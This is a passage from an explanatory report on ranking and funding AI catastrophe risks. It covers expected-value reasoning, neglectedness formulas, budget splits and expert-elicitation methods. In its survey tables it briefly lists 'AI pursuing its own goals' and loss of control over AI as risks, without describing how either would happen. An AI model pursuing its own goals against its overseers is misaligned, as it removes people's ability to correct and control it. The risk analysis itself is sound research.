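The risk r cancels out because a higher r means more danger to remove but also a shorter future to protect. So removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whether that risk is 1% or 50%.

Successive centuries could also rise in value, from v to 2v, 3v and so on. The gain then becomes fv/r, according to the blog of the Uehiro Centre, a research group in Oxford. If the risk is 20% per century, removing all of this century's risk is worth 5v, which is large but far from astronomical. If the risk is 0.2%, removing it is worth 500v. As Harris writes in the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the case for reducing the risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

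The main reply is that the present may be unusually dangerous. Perhaps humanity will learn to control its most dangerous technologies, or spread to other planets, and later centuries will be much safer. Take a 20% risk this century and a programme that reduces it by a hundredth, to 19.8%. The value of the programme, in centuries like ours, depends on what happens afterwards:

| Risk in later centuries | Value of the programme |
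|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 0.01 centuries |
| Falls to 1 in 10,000 from the next century | 20 centuries |
| Falls to 1 in 10,000 after twenty dangerous centuries | 0.3 centuries |

A quick, steep fall in risk makes the programme 2,000 times as valuable, but a fall that comes after twenty dangerous centuries restores very little of that value. Thorstad argues that we have no strong reason to expect a fall as quick and steep as the argument requires.

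Defenders can answer that they don't need to be sure the risk will fall quickly. Even if there is only a 10% chance of that, and the risk otherwise stays at 20%, the programme is still worth about two centuries in expectation. But this answer again gives a large weight to an uncertain possibility, so it won't reassure someone already suspicious of such reasoning.

None of this affects the calculation for people alive today. They benefit from surviving this century even if humanity dies out in a later one.

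### When the model itself is wrong

A very small probability can be less reliable than it looks. When a report says that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, Ord and colleagues point out, that is only the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall chance of disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

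A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be generous. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York put the chance that it would create dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one. Another physicist and Bostrom did later find a flaw in the argument, after the collider had been running for five years. (Their corrected estimate was even lower, which shows that finding an error doesn't always mean the danger was greater.)

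The official risk figure for the Space Shuttle *Challenger* was much too low. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme lost two of its 135 flights.

Ord and colleagues' correction mostly raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, it barely changes a larger estimate. In their example, a probability rises from 10% to 10.001%.

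That example assumes the argument is very unlikely to be flawed, and nobody could say that of a forecast about AI in 2100. Suppose an expert's model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If the true chance in that case is 15%, the overall estimate rises to 7%. If it is 0.5%, the estimate falls to 4.1%. Model error still matters at this level, but it can raise or lower the estimate.

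### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest estimate from a list introduces a different error, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. An estimate can come first because the thing it measures is the greatest or because the estimate is too high. The top of a list therefore tends to contain more overestimates than the rest, even if each estimate was unbiased when it was made.

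Suppose ten programmes would each save exactly 100 lives, and analysts estimate the benefits with random errors that have a standard deviation of 50 lives. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 177 on average, so whoever funds that programme should expect it to save fewer lives than estimated.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move the less reliable ones further. Suppose that programmes really do vary, saving 100 lives on average with a standard deviation of 50. Analysts estimate 200 lives for a vaccination programme, with a typical error of 25. They estimate 300 for a speculative research project, with a typical error of 100. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the weight on each estimate is

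50² / (50² + error²)

That is 80% for the vaccines and 20% for the research. The corrected figures are 180 lives for vaccines and 140 for research, so the vaccine programme now ranks above the research programme.

Unlikely catastrophes are especially exposed to this problem because their estimates are uncertain and can be very high. But the correction moves estimates towards the average of a comparison group, so it depends on which group is used. If AI risks are unlike anything in that group, the correction could introduce a new error. Analysts who use it need to say which group they chose and how uncertain they think each estimate is.

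### Which objections apply at one to ten per cent

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are far higher than the probabilities in most of these thought experiments. Median expert estimates of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 are mostly between 1% and about 10%. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on tiny probabilities either, since he considered estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century fairly typical.

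Price concludes that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI. He compares the risk with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. To dismiss the danger, critics would then need to be extremely confident that it isn't real. This is a good reason to investigate AI risks, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on them or which should come first.

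The objection can return when someone decides what to do. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, and a research programme would cut it by a thousandth, to 4.995%. The programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the programme would save 40,000 lives in expectation. If 1,000 researchers contribute equally, each has a 1 in 20 million chance of making the difference. Under a threshold of one in a million, every researcher should ignore the benefit, although a government should count it when deciding whether to fund the programme. People who favour thresholds can avoid this by applying them to the whole group, but they then need a rule for which efforts belong together.

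Thorstad's argument is stronger when the forecast probabilities are high. An expert who gives 10% for extinction this century and expects the danger to continue can't also assume a billion-year future. The optimizer's curse applies at any probability, and a survey that ranks 24 risks has many chances to place an overestimated one near the top. The dismal theorem matters less, since a 5% chance of 800 million deaths is a serious problem whether or not the tail beyond it is fat.

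That 5% chance comes to 40 million expected deaths by 2100. Malaria will kill about 44 million people over the same period if it keeps killing 600,000 a year. For people who give no extra weight to extinction or future generations, the two problems are similar in size. Which one should get the next million dollars depends on how many deaths the money would prevent in each case and how much others are already spending.

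## How asking about neglectedness changes the ranking

How much people already spend on a risk describes their response to it, not the risk itself. If a government set aside $500 million for defences against engineered pandemics, that risk would immediately become less neglected, but its probability and likely death toll would stay the same until someone used the money.

Spending more on a neglected risk is worthwhile only if the risk is large enough to matter and the extra money can reduce it.

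### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky combined these three considerations around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a charitable project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version in late 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses it to compare world problems. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three fractions:

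importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a danger kills 10,000 people a year and the world spends $10 million a year preventing it. Solving 1% of the problem saves 100 lives. If each 1% increase in spending solves 0.05% of the problem, an extra $1 million, a 10% increase, solves 0.5% and saves 50 lives.

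The product is true by definition, so it implies nothing by itself about what future work will achieve, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out. Someone still has to estimate how much of the problem more money would solve, and that amount may change as spending grows.

### Why current spending matters

People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money usually does less good than earlier money. Cotton-Barratt proposes a more exact rule, the "law of logarithmic returns", for fields that contain many separate problems. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. If the cheap problems are no more valuable than the expensive ones, solving each group of ten does about the same amount of good, but the groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold increase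 in spending therefore brings roughly the same benefit as the last, and each doubling brings roughly the same benefit as the previous doubling.

If B is the good that solving the whole problem would do and z is the amount spent so far, the total benefit then grows as kB × ln(z), where k measures tractability. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve:

marginal value = kB / z

For a risk, B is the expected harm. If several risks are equally tractable, the one with the most expected harm per dollar of current spending should get the next dollar. (The formula keeps this form with annual spending if funding has been growing at a steady rate.)

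Cotton-Barratt reached the same formula for a single problem of unknown difficulty, such as finding a vaccine. Here k is roughly p / ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. If there is an even chance of success by 100 times today's spending, k is about 0.11, and if reaching an even chance would take 1,000 times today's spending, k is about 0.07. A tenfold increase in estimated difficulty therefore lowers the estimated value of the next dollar by only a third, although k can still be close to zero for a problem that is probably impossible.

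80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year goes to global health and less than $100 million to tackling factory farming, a ratio of at least 3,000 to 1. Because spending can differ this much between problems, neglectedness can dominate a ranking. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives it too much weight.

The logarithmic rule is an approximation that can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than all the others. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, researchers work on 100 problems at the same time, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduces the marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the rule predicts a factor of 2.

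### Two more orders for A, B and C

Suppose that current spending on the three invented risks from the first section is as follows:

| Risk | Expected deaths | Current spending | Expected deaths per $1 million spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $1 million | 90 |
| B | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | $10 million | 100 |

Ranking the risks from least to most spending gives A, C, B. Ranking them by marginal value gives C, A, B, if all three are equally tractable. B has the most expected deaths but comes last, because it has ten times as many as C but receives a hundred times as much money.

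The last column has to be multiplied by k to give lives saved. If doubling the spending on any of these risks would remove a tenth of it, k is about 0.14. The next $1 million would then save about 14 lives if it went to C, 9 if it went to A and between 1 and 2 if it went to B. (A's figure is below the 13 that 0.14 × 90 suggests because the extra million would double its spending, and the later dollars would do less than the earlier ones.)

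Ranking A, B and C by likelihood, conditional severity, expected harm, spending and marginal value gives a different order each time, which covers five of the six possible orders. The sixth (B, A, C) came from ranking by expected harm when A also carried a 0.1% chance of a million deaths.

C's lead over A is fragile, because A would come first if the true chance of C were half the assumed 0.01%. Also, after about $1.1 million of extra spending on C, the next dollar would do as much good against A. The ranking therefore shows only where the next dollars would do the most good, and isn't enough to divide a whole budget. B's last place is more secure, since B would have to be more than nine times as tractable as A to overtake A.

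An expert asked which risk is "most neglected" could reasonably give either of the new orders, answering A if they consider only the amount of money or C if they consider money relative to the size of the risk. The difference matters if researchers then combine the answers with a severity or expected-harm score, because the second answer already accounts for size. Multiplying the last column of the table by expected deaths counts size twice and puts B level with C, although the next dollar does ten times as much good against C.

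### What large companies acknowledge

Outsiders usually can't see how much a company spends on each AI risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead used public statements as a rough measure of attention. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, then searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked passages that recognised any of the 24 risks in the Delphi study, and people checked the results. A company counted as recognising a risk if it acknowledged that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

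Among the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that the figure for the top 1,000 is 62%. These are some of the results for the top 100:

| Risk | Companies acknowledging it | In the experts' top five by severity? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | No |
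| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Yes |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 2% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 0% | Yes |

Across the risks, companies' acknowledgement and expert-judged severity had a rank correlation of −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28. Companies might therefore acknowledge the more severe risks clearly less than the less severe ones, or slightly more. The interval rules out a strong positive correlation, which we would expect if companies talked most about the risks that the experts considered worst.

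Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if their own industry was vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on the experts' five-point scale. Even so, companies in industries rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk failed to mention it 77% of the time. Being responsible for a risk made no apparent difference. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI models, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged that AI might pursue goals of its own.

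Saeri and colleagues call disclosure an imperfect proxy. A company may manage a risk well but not disclose it, to protect a competitive advantage, or it may mention a risk and do nothing. In the top 100, 71 companies reported some kind of safeguard and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described safeguards without naming any of the 24 risks. The researchers may also have missed documents. They emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

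The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed. This probably makes dangerous capabilities look more neglected than they are, since OpenAI tests its models for several of them under its own framework. The zero for power centralisation is also hard to interpret, because companies tend to report risks to their own finances, and a very large company has little reason to list its own influence as a danger to others.

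None of these percentages can replace z in the formula. If none of the 100 companies mentions a risk, setting z to zero would make the value of the next dollar infinite, even though universities, charities and governments may be working on that risk. 80,000 Hours avoids this problem by assuming that every issue receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### Asking people how prepared the world is

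A survey can also ask directly about the response to each risk. For the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (July 2025), more than 1,100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 136 countries rated the likelihood and severity of 28 global risks from 1 to 7. Multiplying the two ratings gave each risk's importance. Respondents also rated how well multilateral institutions could identify each risk, make it less likely and limit its damage. The preparedness score is the average of those three ratings, as the United Nations' *Risk Explorer* explains.

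| Risk | Rank by importance | Preparedness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 1 | 4.8 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 3 | 4.0 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 4.2 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14 | 3.9 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 4.1 |
| Power concentration driven by technology | 19 | 4.1 |
| Space-based event | 28 | 3.6 |

Respondents put climate inaction first for both importance and institutional preparedness, and events in space last for both. They generally thought institutions were somewhat better prepared for the risks they considered more important, with a rank correlation a little under 0.4 across all 28 risks.

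The United Nations combined the two scores to identify 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", which are important risks that institutions are poorly prepared for. The list includes AI, which ranked 17th by importance, but not climate inaction, which ranked first. A government that adopted the list would move AI ahead of climate policy without changing its view of how likely or severe either problem is.

But poor preparedness doesn't always mean neglect. Institutions can be poorly prepared for a danger because nobody has paid for protection, or because the money spent has achieved little. The questions also covered only multilateral institutions. Banks and national governments do much of the work on cybersecurity, so that risk could score badly on preparedness and still receive a great deal of money.

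When respondents chose what prevents better management of the 28 risks, they named weak governance or coordination 1,568 times and inadequate funding 640 times. An extra dollar may do little for a risk whose management depends on an agreement between governments, even if little is currently spent on it.

### Indirect evidence on tractability

Comparing the Delphi study's estimates with and without new safeguards gives a rough idea of how much the experts thought "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and companies could achieve. These are the average chances of catastrophe by 2030 for some of the risks:

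| Risk | No new safeguards | Cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics fell by almost ten percentage points, one of the largest drops, which put it below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). A government would therefore get a different list if it asked which dangers would remain after sensible policies than if it asked about dangers without those policies. Power centralisation fell by about seven points. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

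Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why the probabilities of the likelier catastrophes fell more. Experts may believe those risks are more tractable, they may know that work on them has already begun, or the falls may be larger because a high probability has more room to drop. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their study design.

The explanations have different implications for spending. Greater tractability is a reason to spend more on reducing a risk. If work has already begun, the risk is less neglected, so the next dollar does less good. If the falls only reflect how high the first estimates were, they add nothing to those estimates.

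Comparing proportions removes part of the third problem. Safeguards that halve every risk would cut a 20% chance by ten percentage points and a 10% chance by five, but they would be equally effective against both. By this measure, the assumed efforts remove almost 60% of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics and about 40% from power centralisation. This difference is much smaller than the gaps in spending between world problems that 80,000 Hours describes.

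Even the proportions don't measure tractability as the formula defines it, because nobody told the experts how much the efforts would cost. One expert may have imagined a new reporting rule and another an international treaty. A better question would specify the increase in effort, such as how far the chance of catastrophe would fall if spending on a particular risk doubled.

### When low spending is a poor guide

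A problem may be neglected because people tried to solve it and failed. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but only a few institutes work on its underlying causes. Many scientists think ageing is very hard to slow, which is a good reason to spend less on it. Low spending is more encouraging when it has nothing to do with difficulty, for example because the people at risk are not yet born and can't vote or pay for protection. It would therefore help to ask experts how much attention an AI risk gets and, if it gets little, why.

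Current spending also matters less if returns don't diminish. When a charity hands out mosquito nets, the millionth net may protect a family as well as the first, so the amount already spent has little effect on the value of another net until most families have one. Some projects have increasing returns. Suppose the only defence against C is a warning system that costs $50 million, does nothing until it is complete and would then halve the risk. If $10 million has already been spent, the next $39 million would save nobody, and the million after that would save 500 lives in expectation. C would be a good choice for a government with $40 million, but a poor one for a donor with $1 million unless others were going to fund the rest.

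The philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage". Leverage describes how existing work affects the value of additional work, so it allows for constant or increasing returns. 80,000 Hours thinks that whole problem areas usually have diminishing returns, and that increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation.

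It can also be unclear whose effort counts. Few laboratories study ageing itself, but much biomedical research contributes to understanding it. Similarly, a bank's fraud department may reduce AI-assisted scams without an AI risk budget. Suppose A is this kind of scam, and banks spend $9 million on equally useful work in addition to the $1 million aimed directly at it. Total spending is then $10 million, and A's expected deaths per million dollars fall from 90 to 9, just below B's 10.

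80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and accounts for other effort by lowering its estimate of tractability. This gives the same answer as counting all effort, because doubling the $1 million of direct effort on A would raise the $10 million total by only 10% and solve correspondingly less of the problem. It would be a mistake to measure neglectedness using only the $1 million and then assume that doubling it would achieve as much as doubling the full $10 million.

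A donor also has to consider how others will react. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that they won't, but notes that new spending can attract more money by showing that a field is worthwhile, or lead other funders to withdraw by using up the best opportunities. If another funder takes $1 million out of C for every million a donor puts in, the donation does no extra good against C, and its real effect depends on where the other funder's money goes.

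Finally, the ranking depends on how risks are divided. Suppose half of B's expected deaths come from a danger that receives $990 million and half from another that receives $10 million. B as a whole has 10 expected deaths per million dollars and ranks last. If the two dangers are listed separately, the less funded one has 500 expected deaths per million dollars, five times as many as C, and ranks first. The Delphi study lists AI-written malware and AI-designed bioweapons as a single entry, so if one of them receives most of the money, asking how neglected "weapons and cyberattacks" are could hide the neglect of the other.

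## Ways to elicit a portfolio of risks

When the three invented risks were ranked by the value of the next dollar, B came last, but that doesn't mean it should lose its budget. A risk portfolio divides limited resources among risks rather than just ordering them, and the lowest-ranked risk can still deserve most of the money.

### Dividing the money among A, B and C

The world spends $1,011 million in total on the three risks. Suppose one government controlled all of it and could start again. If returns are logarithmic, as in the previous section, the best division makes the next dollar worth the same for every risk, because otherwise the government could save more lives by moving a dollar from one to another. If the risks are also equally tractable, then

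budget for a risk = total budget × its expected deaths / expected deaths from all the risks

| Risk | Expected deaths | Current spending | Best split | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $1 million | $8 million | 27 fewer deaths |
| B | 10,000 | $1,000 million | $912 million | 133 more deaths |
| C | 1,000 | $10 million | $91 million | 319 fewer deaths |

(The last column assumes, as before, that doubling the spending on a risk removes a tenth of it.)

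The new split saves 213 lives overall and leaves B with nine-tenths of the money. Only the last $88 million or so spent on B would do more good elsewhere. If the government took the ranking as a reason to move $500 million from B to C, it would prevent 567 deaths from C, but 1,000 more people would die from B.

According to Saeri and colleagues, the risk management standard ISO 31000 recommends much the same rule, which is to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The rule is only as good as the assumption of equal logarithmic returns. Under other assumptions, the best split of the same $1,011 million can look very different:

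| Assumption about returns | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar (logarithmic returns) | $8 million | $912 million | $91 million |
| The same, but C is twice as tractable | $8 million | $836 million | $167 million |
| Doubling the spending lowers that value by only 29% | $0.1 million | $1,001 million | $10 million |
| Doubling the spending lowers that value by 75% | $68 million | $716 million | $227 million |

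In the third row, the current division between B and C is right. C's best budget ranges from $10 million to $227 million, even though its probability and death toll are the same in every row. Experts therefore need to say how quickly returns on spending diminish, as well as how dangerous each risk is.

Some budgets can't change smoothly. If the only defence against C is the $50 million warning system from the previous section, C should get $50 million. Spending $30 million would buy nothing, and budgeting $91 million would waste $41 million.

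The calculation also assumes that each dollar reduces only one risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that one AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so safeguards in the model could reduce several risks at once. Suppose such a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent 9 deaths from A, 50 from B and 50 from C. Taking the $50 million proportionally from the best split would lead to about 81 more deaths. The safeguard would prevent 109 deaths in total, so it is worth funding, even though it wouldn't be if it were judged on any one of the three risks alone. When many measures work like this, it makes more sense to divide the budget among measures than among risks.

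### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

These calculations need estimates of harm and tractability, and for most AI risks the only source is expert judgement. The simplest method is to ask experts separately and average their answers. A Delphi study also gives the experts anonymous feedback and lets them revise their answers. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of earlier experiments, reports that Delphi groups did better than simple averages in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Panels in laboratory experiments often have less expertise than real Delphi panels and get different feedback, so these results may not carry over to a survey like the one by Saeri and colleagues.

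The review found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* tested 227 people on ten factual questions with percentage answers and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. Delphi beat ordinary meetings on two questions and matched them on eight. However, the task didn't require people to pool different knowledge, which is a main reason to bring together AI experts from several fields.

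The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to the Delphi approach. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Experts study the question and privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate.
2. They see one another's answers, then discuss the evidence and what the question means.
3. They privately give a second estimate, without having to agree.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

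*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the density of coral-eating starfish. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and later compared their forecasts with what happened. After the discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate, though the groups' averages improved only slightly. The largest individual corrections usually came from people who had misunderstood a question. This is encouraging for AI surveys, where experts have disagreed about whether to count one scam or five years of scams.

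Hemming and colleagues couldn't identify the best forecasters in advance. Years of experience and self-rated expertise were not meaningfully related to accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate people. Combining all 58 people who completed both rounds into one group worked no better than an average group of five to nine. An AI survey might therefore gain more from several small discussion groups than from one large panel.

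In a second test, 25 people predicted whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average final prediction was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Twenty of the 25 people became more accurate after discussion. Of the 625 individual predictions, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same.

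Everyone in both experiments discussed the questions before answering again, so some of the improvement could have come from answering a second time. The participants also predicted things that researchers could check within months or had already checked. The results are therefore good evidence that the protocol improves ordinary estimates, but weaker evidence that it improves estimates of the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

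### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more influence to experts who do better on test questions. These questions ask about quantities in the experts' field whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, experts give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being above the true value, a middle value, and a high value with a 95% chance of being above it. They then answer the questions of interest in the same way.

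The organisers then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how well an expert's stated probabilities fit the true values. For example, an expert whose 90% ranges were reliable would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of missing five or more of ten questions. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't get a good overall score by giving very wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores and give experts with a higher product more weight in the final estimate.

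*Expert Elicitation* reports that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of those studies. That comparison is biased towards performance weighting, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

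Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, made a fairer comparison with 530 experts in 49 studies. They set the weights with about 80% of the test questions and compared the methods on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since their statistical accuracy was slightly lower. Cooke developed the method and co-wrote both comparisons, so independent tests would be useful.

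Good test questions resemble the questions the experts will be asked afterwards. An organiser can test a food safety expert on last year's contamination rate before asking about next year's, but can't test an AI expert on past AI catastrophes. The organiser would have to use short-term questions about AI and hope that people who answer them well also judge long-term risks well.

### The accuracy of the 2022 forecasters

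The 2022 tournament on existential risks gives some evidence about that hope. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

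Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

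Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would not have consistently raised or lowered the group's estimates of catastrophe. The experts were less wrong about the speed of AI progress, which matters for AI risk, but someone can predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge whether a capable system would be dangerous.

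The choice of questions also limits what the check can show. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would predict that no unprecedented catastrophe will ever occur, so its good score provides little evidence about such events.

Even when the final outcome is known, we may learn little about which forecasters to trust. Suppose one group gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If no catastrophe happens, the first group will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%. An observer who began by trusting them equally should then be about 52% confident in the first group and 48% in the second. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, which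 superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. We will learn more from those results about the pace of AI than about the chance of a catastrophe.

### Ranking from standard risk sheets

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for cases where people agree on the facts about a set of risks but rank them differently because they care about different harms. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) observed that earlier exercises had described risks inconsistently, used materials that made comparison hard, and rarely checked whether another group would produce the same ranking.

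In the Carnegie Mellon method, as the EPA, the US environmental agency, describes it, experts write a summary sheet for each risk, and jury-like groups of ordinary people rank the risks. Every sheet covers the same attributes, such as average deaths per year, the most deaths in a single event and how well scientists understand the danger. Participants first rank the risks privately, judging each risk as a whole. They then rank the attributes by importance, and the organisers use those answers to calculate a second ranking of the risks. Participants compare the two rankings, discuss the differences and agree on a group ranking. Finally, they each rank the risks privately again, and may disagree with the group.

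When 218 risk managers used the method to rank dangers at an imaginary school, their overall and calculated rankings were fairly consistent. Later, 26 members of the American public used it to rank ten dangers, including hurricanes, pandemics and terrorism. In the three groups, the average correlation between two people's rankings rose from between 0.15 and 0.44 to between 0.54 and 0.77. This doesn't necessarily mean the rankings became more accurate, since there was no correct ranking to compare them with.

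The groups disagreed most about terrorists detonating a nuclear weapon. One ranked it first and another sixth, largely because participants disagreed about whether it was likely. A summary sheet for loss of control over AI would have the same problem. It could describe the arguments and give a range of estimates, but participants would still have to decide which estimates to believe.

The method also takes time, with the ten-risk exercise lasting five to six hours. Researchers have generally limited it to six to 14 risks because longer lists confuse people. A group could use it for a shortlist of AI risks, but probably not for all 24 in the Delphi study at once.

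### Top threes, rankings, pairs and budgets

The answer format determines how much researchers learn. Suppose an expert thinks the best division of money among risks A, B and C is $8 million, $912 million and $91 million. The expert would name B as the single top priority, rank the three B, C, A, and in pairwise choices pick B over C, B over A and C over A. The expert would give the same answers if they wanted to give B just $1 million more than C. *Augmenting the deliberative method for ranking risks*, a paper on work at the US Department of Homeland Security, notes that an order alone doesn't show the relative or absolute size of the risks.

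Choosing a top three is quick and suits a survey that only needs to find out what experts are worried about, but it leaves the other risks unordered. A full ranking orders them all, but few people can have a considered view about which of 24 risks should be 16th and which 17th.

Each pairwise choice is easier to make, and the choices can reveal contradictions, such as an expert who prefers B to C, C to A and A to B. Comparing every pair of 24 risks would take 276 choices, so each expert would have to answer only some of them. Combining experts' choices can also produce a contradiction that no individual made. If three experts rank the risks B, C, A; C, A, B; and A, B, C, then two prefer B to C, two prefer C to A, and two prefer A to B, so no risk beats both of the others.

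Dividing a budget is the only one of these formats that produces a portfolio directly. But each answer combines the expert's values with their views on harm, tractability and current spending, so if two experts give C different amounts, researchers can't tell why. Researchers also have to specify whether the expert is dividing all the money or only an additional sum, because someone with the beliefs above would give most of the total to B but the next million dollars to C.

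People tend to start from an equal division, which could be especially harmful here. Giving A, B and C $337 million each would cause about 990 more deaths than the current spending. This concern and most of the others about formats rest on reasoning. Researchers could test them by randomly assigning experts to different formats and asking the same people again a month later. A format in which people often contradict their earlier answers would be a poor basis for a budget.

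### Combining the experts' answers

Estimates of catastrophe are often skewed, with many low answers and a few very high ones. In that case, the mean and the median can put two risks in opposite orders. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that each of two risks will cause a catastrophe:

| Risk | Five estimates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 40% | 8.7% | 1% |
| K | 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% | 4% | 4% |

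J's mean estimated likelihood is more than twice K's, but one expert's answer accounts for over 90% of J's mean. K's median estimate is four times J's.

When one of five experts gives a probability of 40% and the others give much lower figures, the choice between the mean and the median depends on what that expert knows. If each of the five is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability for calculating expected harm, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 40% is itself a serious danger. If the expert misread the question, the median is safer. Discussion can help organisers find out which is the case, and they should report both figures when the ranking of risks depends on the choice.

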